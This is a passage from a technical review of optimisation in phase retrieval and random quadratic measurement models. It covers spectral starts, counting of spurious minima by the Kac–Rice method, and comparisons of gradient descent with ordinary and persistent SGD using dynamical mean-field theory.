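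A spectral start can probably improve on the value 2.14. The Hessian's weights depend on the labels and also on the projections of the random point, which are unrelated to the signal. Annesi and colleagues note that averaging the Hessian over many random points removes the dependence on these projections and leaves a matrix of the type that spectral methods use. The best such matrix is informative from α = 0.5, compared with α = 1.13 for the Hessian at a single point.

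Mathematicians have also made more progress with spectral starts than with random ones. Existing proofs of DMFT cover a fixed number of steps as N tends to infinity, but gradient descent from a random start needs on the order of log N steps to develop an appreciable correlation with the signal. A spectral start avoids this difficulty but creates another, because the starting point is computed from the data.

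Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, proved that DMFT equations with additional terms describe gradient descent for any fixed number of steps after a spectral start. The additional terms account for how the starting point's dependence on the data affects later steps. The result holds for a class of losses that includes a modified quartic loss. The proof expresses each gradient descent step in terms of an AMP algorithm whose updates depend on all earlier iterates, and uses that algorithm's state evolution.

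They also proved that the equations converge to a fixed point if, after a number of steps that does not depend on N, gradient descent enters and remains in a convex region where all eigenvalues of the Hessian are above some positive constant. From then on, the distance to the limit shrinks exponentially.

For phase retrieval, this condition holds with a loss that smoothly reduces the weight of measurements to zero when their label or projection is very large. If α is large enough, the spectral estimate lies within a distance of 0.2 of the signal or its negative when both vectors are scaled to length 1, so their overlap is at least 0.98 in absolute value. Throughout the region within this distance, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is greater than 0.02, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to the signal or its negative.

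The theorem makes the equations rigorous and proves exact recovery with a number of measurements proportional to N. It does not specify how large "large enough" is, so it cannot confirm the value 2.14. It also requires the spectral estimate to be almost correct already, whereas gradient descent in the simulations also succeeded from much rougher estimates.

The known bounds on the Hessian of the plain quartic loss require on the order of N log N measurements and a step size that shrinks as 1/log N. Chen and Shen point out that there is still no proof that gradient flow on this loss finds the signal at any fixed α, even from a spectral start. The conjecture behind the value 13.8, that a fixed α is enough from a random start, is therefore still open.

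## Counting the minima of the phase retrieval loss

Simulations of gradient descent approach their large-N limit so slowly that researchers have also tried to predict the algorithm's threshold from the loss surface alone. The simplest candidate is the α at which the last spurious minimum disappears, because above it gradient descent from almost any starting point should end at the signal or its mirror image.

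### Proofs that the spurious minima vanish

Ju Sun, Qing Qu and John Wright proved that, given on the order of N(log N)³ measurements, every stationary point of the quartic loss, other than the signal and its mirror image, has a direction of negative curvature. Any algorithm that avoids saddles therefore succeeds.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Phase Retrieval with Random Initial Guess*, removed the logarithms by changing the loss. They started from the amplitude loss, the sum of the terms (|h| − y)², which they point out has spurious minima however many measurements there are. The likely reason is its kinks at h = 0, where a projection changes sign. Between the kinks, the loss is a convex quadratic function. All its negative curvature is therefore at the kinks, and any stationary point between them is a minimum, even where the average loss has a saddle.

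They remedy this by rounding off the kink. Wherever |h| is smaller than βy, with β at most ½, they replace |h| by the parabola h²/(2βy) + βy/2, which joins the straight part smoothly. This spreads the negative curvature over a range of projections. For the rounded loss, they prove that a number of measurements proportional to N is enough.

The proof divides space into three regions. Close to the signal and its mirror image, the loss is convex. Where the candidate is nearly perpendicular to the signal, every stationary point is a saddle. In the remaining region, there are no stationary points. To show this, Cai and colleagues compare the slopes and curvatures of the loss with their averages at each point of a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with N, but the probability of a large deviation at any one of them shrinks exponentially with M, so large deviations are unlikely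 anywhere when M is a large enough multiple of N. The theorem does not give this multiple. According to Maillard and colleagues, later proofs reach the same conclusion for the normalised loss.

These theorems give a sufficient condition for gradient descent to succeed, but not a necessary one. The proofs require the loss to resemble its average everywhere, whereas gradient descent visits only the points along its path. Descent can also succeed when spurious minima exist, as long as it doesn't get trapped in them. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, gradient flow succeeds at signal-to-noise ratios well below the one at which the spurious minima disappear. To find out whether phase retrieval has a similar gap, one needs a numerical value for the ratio of samples to dimension at which its spurious minima disappear.

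### The Kac–Rice method

The Kac–Rice formula, named after Mark Kac and Stephen Rice, supplied the count of minima in the spiked matrix-tensor model and also works for phase retrieval. In one dimension, one could try to count the stationary points of a random function by measuring the total length of the stretches where the slope lies between −ε and ε. A stationary point with curvature c contributes a stretch of length 2ε/|c|. Multiplying each stretch by |c| and dividing by 2ε therefore makes every stationary point count exactly once. In many dimensions, the determinant of the Hessian H takes the place of the curvature, and the formula for the average number is

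E[number] = ∫ p_w(0) · E[ |det H(w)| given that ∇L(w) = 0 ] dw.

Here p_w(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at the point w. Restricting the formula to points with overlap m and loss e gives the expected number of stationary points of that kind. This number usually grows or shrinks exponentially with N, and its rate is called the complexity:

Σ(m, e) = lim (1/N) log E[number with overlap m and loss e].

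For example, a complexity of 0.007 corresponds to about 1,100 stationary points at N = 1,000 and about 10³⁰ at N = 10,000, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

In phase retrieval, the gradient and Hessian depend on the candidate through the M pairs of projections and labels. Maillard and colleagues therefore consider every possible joint distribution of these pairs, calculate how many stationary points it contributes, and keep the largest contribution. Two effects compete. If the projections nearly match the labels in size, each measurement has a small slope, so a zero gradient is more likely. But such a match is very improbable for a candidate perpendicular to the signal, and the logarithm of its probability is proportional to −α. More data therefore make the minima rarer. (The determinant also enters the balance.)

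In this form, the calculation is a search over all probability distributions. Maillard and colleagues reduced it to a search over eight numbers, which takes about a minute on a laptop. The solution also gives the joint distribution of projections and labels at the most numerous minima, which is needed to calculate when those minima become unstable. The reduction is not fully rigorous, and they cannot rule out that the search has several solutions, though they never found more than one for minima.

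### Separating minima from saddles

Counting only minima is harder. In *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025) bounded their number for a wide class of losses by requiring that the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum contain no negative eigenvalues. A saddle with only a few downhill directions also meets this condition, because a few eigenvalues do not change the bulk.

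For phase retrieval, that bound is too loose. Maillard and colleagues found that the number of such saddles on the equator grows exponentially with N at every finite α. This makes sense because the average loss is stationary along the whole equator, and a finite amount of data breaks this flat ridge into many separate saddles. The count therefore never reaches zero, although the theorems guarantee that the minima eventually disappear.

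Maillard and colleagues added the condition that the loss must not curve downwards in the direction of the signal. Every minimum satisfies this condition, so the result is still an upper bound on the number of minima. For the normalised loss with a = 0.01, the condition starts to affect the bound at α ≈ 7.0, and the complexity on the equator reaches zero at α ≈ 7.49.

### Average and typical numbers

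If the complexity is negative, the expected number of minima tends to zero, and so does the probability that any exist, since it cannot exceed the expected number. A positive complexity does not show that a typical data set has minima, because a few unusual data sets can dominate the average. Suppose that at N = 1,000 one data set in 20,000 has 10¹³ minima and all the others have none. The average is then 500 million, but a randomly drawn data set will almost certainly have no minima. The complexity can stay positive in the limit even if the unusual data sets become exponentially rarer as N grows, because their number of minima can also grow exponentially.

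Physicists call the average count annealed and the typical count quenched. The typical count is never larger than the average at the exponential scale, but it is much harder to calculate. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, the two counts were equal or nearly equal for minima with zero overlap. Nobody knows whether they agree for phase retrieval, so 7.49 is an upper estimate of where the minima disappear.

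### The minima on the equator for a = 0.01

For small α, the count predicts spurious minima on the equator over a band of loss values. The band narrows as α increases. The most numerous minima within it are marginally stable.

Maillard and colleagues then calculated where a BBP transition makes these minima unstable towards the signal. The highest minima become unstable at α ≈ 2.76. As α increases, the instability spreads down through the band and reaches the lowest minima at α ≈ 4.39.

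| α | What the calculation gives for the equator, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Below 2.76 | Minima throughout the band, all stable towards the signal |
| 2.76 to 4.39 | High minima unstable, low minima still stable |
| 4.39 to 7.49 | Positive count, but every counted point is unstable towards the signal |
| Above 7.49 | Count is zero |

Between α = 4.39 and α = 7.49, the counted points are saddles, not minima. At α = 6.5, for instance, the complexity is about 0.007, but the Hessian at these points has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards the signal. The count includes them because neither of its conditions excludes them. The condition on the bulk of the spectrum is unaffected by one eigenvalue out of N, and the condition on the signal direction can still hold because the eigenvector is only partly aligned with the signal.

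The second condition can fail to detect the instability. Suppose the outlying eigenvalue is −0.1 and its eigenvector has a squared overlap of 0.3 with the signal direction. If the other eigenvalues contribute an average curvature of 0.5 along the rest of that direction, the total curvature towards the signal is 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.32. The loss then curves upwards towards the signal, even though it curves downwards along the outlying eigenvector.

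Maillard and colleagues conclude that the true trivialisation happens well before 7.49, when the last minima become unstable. At N = 512, a complexity of 0.007 would amount to only about 36 points, so searching for them in a simulation of that size could hardly test the difference.

### Away from the equator

The count also shows that, for a = 0.01, all stationary points at an overlap of 0.4, including saddles, disappear once α exceeds about 4.55. This agrees with the proof by Cai and colleagues, in which stationary points remain only near the signal, its mirror image and the equator.

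Counted across all losses, minima are most numerous on the equator, but minima with a low loss can lie elsewhere. For a = 1 and α = 3, Maillard and colleagues found that minima with half the loss of the most numerous equatorial minima have a positive count only in a band of overlaps away from zero. A descent that stops far below the usual loss has therefore probably reached a point correlated with the signal, even if it has not recovered the signal.

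### Testing the count with gradient descent

Predicting a threshold for gradient descent still requires deciding which minima trap it. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, the highest minima are also the most numerous, so the choice is easy. In phase retrieval, the highest minima are not the most numerous, and the predicted threshold ranges from 2.76 to 4.39 depending on which minima are chosen. Maillard and colleagues assume that the most numerous minima matter. This would be correct if minima at every height had equally large basins of attraction, but nobody knows how large the basins are.

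They tested the assumption at N = 512 with a = 0.01. To suppress the early escape that makes small problems look easy, they held the overlap fixed for 60,000 steps, then let gradient descent run freely for up to 108,000 more. For each combination of α and overlap, they ran 1,000 to 2,400 simulations, each with new data and a new starting point.

The minima where unsuccessful runs got stuck closely matched the calculation. For overlaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, their average loss lay within the predicted band and near the value for the most numerous minima. At zero overlap and α = 3.5 and 4.5, the eigenvalues of the Hessian followed the predicted distribution, including its tails. The joint distribution of projections and labels was visually indistinguishable from the prediction. This agreement is a demanding check because the joint distribution differs greatly from the Gaussian distribution at a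 random start. Maillard and colleagues report that the one-step replica method describes these distributions less accurately, even qualitatively.

For runs held at zero overlap, the success rate crossed 50 percent close to the α at which the most numerous minima become unstable. An earlier analysis of the same loss by Bonnaire and colleagues, using several problem sizes, put the transition at about 4.0. This is clearly above 2.76, where the highest minima become unstable, so those minima are not what stops gradient descent. It is closer to 4.39, where the lowest minima become unstable, and the success rates alone would not firmly exclude them. However, the losses at which the failed runs ended are also more consistent with the most numerous minima.

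Gradient descent succeeds at little more than half the α at which the number of minima reaches zero, so this number does not give the threshold for gradient descent. The threshold can be predicted reasonably well from the instability of the most numerous minima, but this requires an assumption about the dynamics that the landscape alone does not justify.

The agreement is worse for a = 1. The most numerous minima should become unstable at α = 5.94, but the success rates at N = 512 indicate a transition between 4.15 and 5.20. Maillard and colleagues note that the transition is not sharp at this size and that the analysis of several sizes gave about 5.55. Their prediction of 5.94 is closer to 5.55 than the earlier values of 6.55 and 6.9. However, 5.94 and 6.55 are meant to describe the same minima, so at least one of the two calculations must be off by several percent.

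The discrepancy is larger for warm starts. When Maillard and colleagues held the overlap at a positive value before releasing the run, gradient descent succeeded at a much smaller α than predicted, and the gap widened as the initial overlap increased. Part of the reason is that failed runs moved closer to the signal before getting stuck, so they ended at minima with a higher overlap than the prediction assumed. Replacing the initial overlap with the average final overlap of the failed runs brought the measurements closer to the theory but left a clear gap.

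Maillard and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from finite-size effects and the use of average counts. They expect a calculation of the typical count to lower the predicted thresholds, which would move them in the right direction. Until someone does this calculation, the method is well supported only for starting points that contain no information about the signal.

### Minima that all look alike

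Montanari and Saeed (2026) made part of this approach rigorous in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*. They proved an upper bound on the growth rate of the expected number of minima for a general class of losses, and reduced the bound to a search over a fixed number of parameters.

They also derived conditions for what they call rate trivialisation. Under these conditions, all minima have the same loss and the same distance from the signal in the large-N limit, and any other minimum is exponentially unlikely. This is weaker than having only one minimum, though they expect the minimum to be unique. If the average loss has a single minimum, the conditions typically hold once α exceeds some constant, whereas earlier general theorems required on the order of N log N measurements.

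Their worked example is regression with the Tukey loss, in which each label is the signed projection of the signal plus noise. For an error t smaller than a cut-off κ, the loss is

(κ²/6) [1 − (1 − t²/κ²)³],

and for larger errors it stays at κ²/6. An extremely wrong label therefore exerts no pull on the candidate, but the flat part makes the loss non-convex.

Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent at N = 200 from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets. All 30 runs on a data set ended at the same point when α was large, but far apart when it was small. The change occurred near a threshold that Montanari and Saeed had derived by a heuristic argument. Their proof requires a larger α, so its condition is stricter than necessary, as in the theorems on phase retrieval.

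The theorem does not apply directly to phase retrieval. It requires the curvature of each term to be bounded, but the curvature grows without limit in both the quartic and the normalised loss as the projection increases. The bound also depends on the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum, and Maillard and colleagues expect the saddles on the equator to keep bounds of this type from ever reaching zero in phase retrieval.

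### The lowest loss at each overlap

Stojnic (2025), in *Phase transition of descending phase retrieval algorithms*, arrives at much lower thresholds without counting minima. For each overlap and each length of the candidate, Stojnic calculates a lower bound on the smallest loss that any such candidate achieves. For the amplitude loss and candidates as long as the signal, the bound per unknown is

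( √(α f(m)) − √(1 − m²) )²,

f(m) = 2 − (4/π) [ √(1 − m²) + m arcsin m ],

or zero if the first bracket is negative. The function f(m) is the average loss per measurement at a candidate chosen without looking at the data. Near the equator, the first bracket equals a constant plus

m² [ ½ − √α / (π √f(0)) ].

The bound falls from the equator towards the signal if this coefficient is negative. Since f(0) = 2 − 4/π, that requires α > π²/2 − π ≈ 1.793. Stojnic concludes that above this threshold every algorithm that only moves downhill reaches the signal, provided the candidate never becomes longer than the signal. A sharper bound lowers the threshold to about 1.4.

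The conclusion is much stronger than the calculation supports. The smallest loss at a given overlap describes only the best candidate with that overlap, and gradient descent has no way of staying at those candidates. The smallest loss can fall steadily as the overlap increases even if there are many spurious minima at higher losses. Cai and colleagues also state that the amplitude loss has spurious minima at every α, which is hard to reconcile with the success of every descending algorithm.

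Stojnic's simulations at N = 300 come close to the predicted values, but all runs began from a spectral estimate rather than a random start. The most successful procedure alternated between two versions of gradient descent and repeatedly flipped the signs of 5 to 10 percent of the candidate's entries. It solved some instances at α ≈ 1.5. Plain gradient descent from the same start began to work at about 2.3, close to the 2.14 that Bonnaire and colleagues found for a different loss and spectral start. Stojnic attributes the higher threshold partly to candidates that grow longer than the signal. The values 1.4 and 1.793 should therefore not be compared with thresholds for gradient descent from a random start.

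### Predicting what efficient algorithms reach

In *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, Montanari and Zhou (2026) study the range of α in which many well-separated solutions are nearly optimal. They ask how low a loss an efficient algorithm can reach and how well its solution predicts new data, rather than counting the near-optimal solutions.

They use "trivialisation" in a different sense. Above their trivialisation threshold, the best solution is unique, correlated with the signal and in a convex region. A suitable efficient algorithm can find it. Spurious minima with a higher loss may still exist, so this threshold can be lower than the α at which the last spurious minimum disappears.

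For smaller α, Montanari and Zhou constructed a two-stage message-passing algorithm and proved what loss it reaches. They expect no efficient algorithm to do better, because researchers have proved matching limits in related models of glasses for algorithms whose output changes in a controlled way when the data change. Montanari and Zhou also used the replica method to predict the best loss achievable with unlimited computation, but those predictions remain conjectures.

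In their numerical example, each label is the projection of the signal when that is positive and zero otherwise, plus noise. The algorithm fits the labels with a different function, a mixture of a linear and a quadratic term. Gradient descent on the sphere closely followed the values calculated for the two-stage algorithm, in both the loss it reached and its overlap with the signal. Bayes-optimal AMP, which uses the correct model of the labels and does not minimise this loss, made substantially smaller errors on new data.

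## Stochastic gradient descent against gradient descent in phase retrieval

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can leave stable minima of the full loss that gradient descent would stay in, because each SGD step follows the loss on only part of the data, which generally has different minima. To test how much this helps in phase retrieval, Mignacco and colleagues compared gradient descent, two kinds of SGD and Langevin dynamics on the quartic loss, keeping the candidate w on the sphere. They knew of no earlier results on this problem for SGD that reuses its measurements.

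### Ordinary and persistent SGD

Multi-pass SGD uses every measurement many times. In its ordinary form, each measurement enters the batch with probability b at every step, whether or not it was in the previous batch. The update is

w ← w − (η/b) Σᵢ sᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w),

followed by a rescaling of w to length √N. Here η is the step size, ℓᵢ is the term that measurement i contributes to the loss, and sᵢ is 1 if the measurement is in the batch and 0 if it is not. Dividing by b makes the average step the same as in gradient descent, which is the case b = 1.

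Persistent SGD replaces the batch gradually. *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for a classification problem. At each step, a measurement outside the batch enters with probability η/τ, and one inside leaves with probability η(1 − b)/(bτ). These probabilities keep a fraction b of the data in the batch on average.

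Time here means the number of steps multiplied by η. A measurement stays out of the batch for an average time τ, called the persistence time, and stays in for an average time τb/(1 − b). With b = 0.5, τ = 1 and η = 0.01, both periods average 100 steps, compared with two steps in ordinary SGD with the same b.

### Why only persistent SGD keeps its noise

As the step size shrinks, ordinary SGD turns into gradient descent, but persistent SGD does not. To see why, take a stretch of time Δ during which w hardly moves, and look at the contribution of a single measurement. The factor sᵢ/b that multiplies its gradient has mean 1 and variance (1 − b)/b. In ordinary SGD, this factor fluctuates independently in each of the Δ/η steps, and each fluctuation is multiplied by η. In units of the squared gradient, their sum has variance

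(Δ/η) · η² · (1 − b)/b = ηΔ(1 − b)/b,

which vanishes with η. Smaller steps average over more batches in the same time.

In persistent SGD, the fluctuations at two moments separated by a time t have correlation exp(−t/(bτ)), whatever the step size. If Δ is much longer than bτ, the variance of the sum is about 2τΔ(1 − b), which does not depend on η. For the values above, the variance is Δ, a hundred times the 0.01Δ for ordinary SGD.

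Mignacco and colleagues checked the small-η limit in simulations by lowering η from 0.01 to 0.0001. The average curves of ordinary SGD came to match those of gradient descent, while the curve of persistent SGD remained different.

This argument assumes that the batch is a fixed fraction of the data. If the batch instead holds a fixed number of measurements, such as ten, b shrinks as N grows, and the variance depends on η/b. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, proved that ordinary SGD keeps its noise at large N if η shrinks in proportion to b. In the limit, the times at which the algorithm uses a given measurement form a Poisson process. If η shrinks faster than b, the limit is gradient flow.

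The ratio of step size to batch size also serves as an effective temperature in studies of neural networks, such as *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025). In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) use this ratio to set the noise strength in a continuous approximation to SGD. The theorems in both 2026 papers require the gradient of each loss term to grow at most linearly with the projection. The gradient of each quartic loss term grows as the cube of the projection, so these theorems do not cover the experiments below.

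Small steps remove the noise of ordinary SGD, with one puzzling exception. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a classification problem in which SGD with very small steps did not approach gradient flow. One possible reason is that their update does not divide by b. The average gradient from the data is then scaled down by a factor of b, but the penalty on the length of the weights is not, so SGD on average minimises a different loss.

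### The main experiment

Mignacco and colleagues set α = 3 and N = 1,000, which gives 3,000 measurements. Every run began with an overlap of about 0.2 with the signal and took steps of size 0.01. Both kinds of SGD used batches of half the data, and persistent SGD had a persistence time of 1. They ran each algorithm 500 times, with new data each time, and counted the runs that had reached a loss below 10⁻⁷ by time 1,000, or 100,000 steps.

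| | Runs with near-zero loss by time 1,000 | Average number of consecutive steps in the batch | Full passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9% | all | 100,000 |
| Ordinary SGD | 30% | 2 | 50,000 |
| Persistent SGD | 99% | 100 | 50,000 |

With 500 runs per algorithm, the statistical uncertainty is about two percentage points at most, so chance cannot explain these differences.

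Individual runs of gradient descent showed long plateaus in the overlap, separated by sudden jumps. These plateaus disappeared in persistent SGD, and ordinary SGD fell between the two.

A plausible explanation is that the gradients from individual measurements are nonzero at a spurious minimum but cancel when summed. Using only half of the measurements upsets this balance, so w starts to move. Ordinary SGD switches to a different half after a step or two, which moves w in another direction. Persistent SGD keeps much the same half for dozens of steps, which is long enough to carry w out of a shallow minimum. At the signal, each measurement's gradient is zero, so no choice of batch can move w away.

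### Batch size, persistence time and temperature

Mignacco and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, again at α = 3 and an initial overlap of 0.2, and tracked the median of 250 runs. Each source of noise worked best at an intermediate strength.

For persistent SGD with τ = 1, the researchers tried batch fractions b from 0.01 to 1. Batches containing a sizeable fraction of the data worked best, whereas studies of deep networks on real data often favour small batches. At b = 0.01, the batch holds only about 30 measurements for 1,000 unknowns, and dividing by b multiplies each measurement's contribution to the gradient by 100. The researchers had to reduce the step size from 0.01 to 0.0025 for this batch fraction, so the comparison with larger batches changes both batch size and step size.

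The persistence time τ ranged from 0.05 to 5 at b = 0.5. When τ was too short, runs got trapped close to the signal, with plateaus and jumps like those of gradient descent. When τ was too long, the algorithm fitted an almost unchanged half of the data early in the run. Its overlap stalled until about time τ, when enough new measurements had entered the batch, and then rose suddenly.

Langevin dynamics also recovered the signal best at an intermediate temperature. The temperature was held constant until time 700 and then set to zero.

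### Noise that vanishes at the solution

Langevin dynamics needs this cooling because its noise has the same strength everywhere. Near the signal, the loss is roughly quadratic, and at temperature T each of the N directions adds about T/2 to the average loss. At N = 1,000 and T = 1, a run that has found the signal still has a total loss of about 500, or 0.17 per measurement. The user has to choose when to cool the system and how fast.

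The noise of SGD comes from differences between the measurements' gradients. In the quartic loss, measurement i has the gradient (hᵢ² − yᵢ²) hᵢ xᵢ/√N, which vanishes when the projection matches the label. At the signal this holds for every measurement, so the noise disappears. Mignacco and colleagues describe this as built-in annealing with only two settings, b and τ, instead of a temperature schedule. If the labels contained errors, the gradients at the signal would differ from zero and the noise would never disappear completely.

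Mignacco and Urbani measured the noise directly in their classification problem, separating two clouds of points. They compared how strongly the weights respond to a small push with how much they fluctuate without one. At thermal equilibrium, the ratio of the two gives the temperature. When no weights could fit all the data, SGD settled into a steady state with a well-defined effective temperature. For persistent SGD, the ratio was constant only over times longer than it takes to renew the batch. When a perfect fit existed, the effective temperature fell towards zero during the run.

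They also found that, at a fixed step size, the noise of ordinary SGD was strongest at an intermediate batch size. The noise vanishes as the batch approaches the full data set, and it weakens when the batch is very small because their update does not divide by the batch size b. This result does not carry over directly to the phase retrieval experiments, where the update does divide by b and a smaller batch gives each measurement more weight in the update.

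Persistence does not help in every planted problem. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics*, studied planted colouring, in which an algorithm must recover a hidden assignment of colours to the nodes of a network. They found that batch noise behaved almost exactly like thermal noise at a matched temperature, and that persistence made the results worse. Their batch noise does not vanish at the solution, because the algorithm accepts a wrong change of colour whenever the violated constraints lie outside the batch. This may be why batch noise resembles thermal noise in this problem.

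### Better-informed runs can get stuck

To explore the loss landscape, Mignacco and colleagues ran plain gradient descent at α = 2 from warm starts with overlaps of about 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They used one fixed data set for all 50 runs at each level, so every run shared the same loss landscape.

All runs that started at an overlap of 0.8 had recovered the signal by about time 10. But some runs that started lower got stuck for a long time when they reached 0.8. Some runs that started above 0.6 were still stuck at time 10, when others that had started below 0.6 had already recovered the signal.

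The overlap is only one of the N coordinates of w, so two candidates with the same overlap can differ greatly in the others. A fresh start at overlap 0.8 has an average loss of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 per measurement, because the rest of the vector is random and has not been fitted to the data. A run that has climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 has been fitting the labels, so it can have a much lower loss at the same overlap and already be close to a spurious minimum.

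These comparisons between individual runs show that the initial overlap alone does not predict a run's outcome. They are not evidence that a weaker start is better on average, and the strongest start succeeded every time.

These warm starts imitate the spectral starts of the two-step procedure in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval* (Tan and Vershynin, 2023). But they mix the signal with random noise that is independent of the data, whereas the errors of a spectral estimate depend on the same measurements that the descent uses.

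### Random starts

An initial overlap of 0.2 is a considerable head start, since a random start would typically have one that large only at N = 25. All three algorithms had the same head start, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it mainly tests how well they escape from traps at intermediate overlaps, and is a weaker test of how they first find the signal.

Mignacco and colleagues therefore also compared gradient descent and persistent SGD from random starts, at α = 2.5 and with N = 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. They used b = 0.5 and τ = 2 and took the median of 100 runs. Gradient descent got stuck on a plateau, at an overlap that decreased as N grew. Persistent SGD reached the signal at all four sizes, in a time consistent with growth proportional to log N. In problems of similar size, gradient descent from a random start begins to recover the signal at α ≈ 6.

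The researchers suggest that SGD has a lower recovery threshold than gradient descent. The simulations support this for N up to 2,500, but the finite-size effects that make gradient descent look better than it is could do the same for persistent SGD. The natural logarithm of N ranges only from 4.6 to 7.8 in this experiment, so a threshold that drifts upwards with log N could still end up well above 2.5.

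### What the success rates leave open

The success rates of 9, 30 and 99 percent are for one size, one value of α and one time limit, so they do not locate a recovery threshold. The sudden jumps in the gradient descent runs suggest that some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more time. The experiment shows that noise greatly speeds up recovery at α = 3, but not whether gradient descent would eventually reach the same success rate. Kamali and Urbani's fitted thresholds for a related model address this question more directly.

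Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) supports the simulations only in part. Its predictions agreed very well with the average curves of persistent SGD and Langevin dynamics at α = 3, but those runs started at an overlap of 0.7. No such check exists for the main experiment, which started at an overlap of 0.2 and ran for 100,000 steps. Long runs are hard to compute with DMFT because its equations contain functions of two times, which require large tables. At a time step of 0.01, a run up to time 10 requires tables with a million entries, and a run up to time 1,000 would require ten billion.

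Urbani notes that DMFT can handle only persistent SGD when w has to stay on a sphere, so the theory for ordinary SGD is missing. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, proved the equations for ordinary SGD with batch sizes proportional to the size of the dataset, but their examples control the length of w with a penalty rather than fixing it. Their result also covers only a fixed number of steps as N grows, which is too few when w starts at random.

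The researchers also did not tune the algorithms equally. They tried a range of batch sizes and persistence times for persistent SGD, but ran ordinary SGD at a single batch size in the main comparison. By the estimate above, ordinary SGD had a hundredth of the noise of persistent SGD. For Langevin dynamics, they tried several temperatures but only one abrupt cooling, and slower cooling might have done better. Gradient descent has no comparable settings.

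Some of these choices matter. When Mignacco and colleagues replaced the sphere with a penalty on the length of w, ordinary SGD did better with a strong penalty and persistent SGD with a weak one. Dividing the gradient by b helped persistent SGD but made ordinary SGD worse. Noise still helped in these tests, so the advantage over gradient descent looks solid, but the size of the gap between the two kinds of SGD is less certain.

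### Cost per step

SGD's advantage is larger when measured in computation than in steps. A gradient descent step uses all 3,000 measurements, while an SGD step with b = 0.5 uses about 1,500 and takes roughly half the computation. A Langevin step takes about as much computation as a gradient descent step, because it computes the full gradient and adds one random number per unknown.

Persistent SGD also has the practical advantage of moving less data in memory, because its batch barely changes between steps. At the settings of the main experiment, about 15 measurements enter the batch and 15 leave at each step, compared with about 750 each way in ordinary SGD.

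The batch size that reaches the signal in the least time could also differ from the one that needs the least computation. One unit of time takes b/η passes through the data, which is 100 for gradient descent, 50 for SGD at b = 0.5, and only 20 at b = 0.1, where the step size was 0.005.

The algorithms can also be compared by the computation they need when failed runs are restarted. If every attempt succeeded independently with the measured probability, gradient descent would need 49 attempts to reach a 99 percent chance of success, and ordinary SGD would need 13. Gradient descent would then take about a hundred times as much computation as a single run of persistent SGD, and ordinary SGD about 13 times as much. Restarting probably takes more computation than this, because attempts on the same data share the same loss surface, and some data sets are harder than others.

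## Stochastic gradient descent with random quadratic measurements

The phase retrieval experiments compared gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at only a few values of α, so they could not show whether the two have different recovery thresholds. Kamali and Urbani wanted to find out by following both algorithms at infinite N for long enough to see how the recovery time grows as α decreases. They switched to a related model with simpler dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) equations, because those for phase retrieval are too hard to solve over such long times.

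### The model

The signal w* is again a random vector on the sphere of radius √N. Each of the M = αN measurements now uses a symmetric matrix Jᵢ instead of a vector. The entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the diagonal is zero. For a candidate w, let

hᵢ(w) = wᵀJᵢw / (2N),

which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries, also known as a quadratic form. The label is yᵢ = hᵢ(w*), and the loss is

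L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (hᵢ(w) − yᵢ)².

Phase retrieval is closely related, because its labels (xᵢ · w*)²/N are also quadratic forms. But each matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ contains only N independent random numbers, compared with about N²/2 for each matrix here.

As in phase retrieval, w* and −w* both fit the labels perfectly. According to earlier work by Yan Fyodorov, cited by Kamali and Urbani, these are the only perfect solutions when α > 1 and the candidate's length is fixed. The loss is still glassy, with many spurious minima that trap the algorithms when α is too small.

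A random start gives as little guidance as in phase retrieval, because the average loss has the same shape. On the sphere, the average loss per measurement at a candidate with overlap m is ½(1 − m²), half the phase retrieval value.

Ordinary SGD uses the same update as in phase retrieval. Each measurement enters the batch with probability b, and the step for the selected measurements is η/b. The length of w can change, unlike in the main phase retrieval experiments. If C is the squared length divided by N, the average loss per measurement is ¼(1 − 2m² + C²). A candidate with no overlap can therefore halve its average loss by shrinking towards zero.

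### Why the equations are easier to solve

Both hᵢ(w) and the label yᵢ are linear in the Gaussian entries of Jᵢ, so for a fixed candidate w the error hᵢ(w) − yᵢ is also Gaussian. Urbani contrasts this with the usual case in supervised learning, where the errors are not Gaussian even if the data are, because the model's output depends non-linearly on the data.

For two fixed candidates with overlaps m and m′ and a normalised inner product C with each other, the covariance of the errors on one measurement is

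½ (1 − m² − m′² + C²).

The candidates that SGD produces depend on the data. The DMFT equations account for this dependence with the response function R. They determine m, C and R one step at a time from earlier values, whereas solving the equations for phase retrieval requires repeated guesses.

The only remaining randomness is the batch history of a typical measurement, which is a sequence of zeros and ones. Kamali and Urbani averaged over 1,000 such histories, and at b = 0.1 they found similar recovery times when they used 10,000. Gradient descent needs no averaging because its sequence contains only ones, so they could follow it for longer than SGD.

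The model is much less convenient to simulate than phase retrieval. With N = 1,000 and α = 2, its matrices contain about a billion independent numbers, compared with two million for phase retrieval. All the results below come from the DMFT equations.

### Recovery times and fitted thresholds

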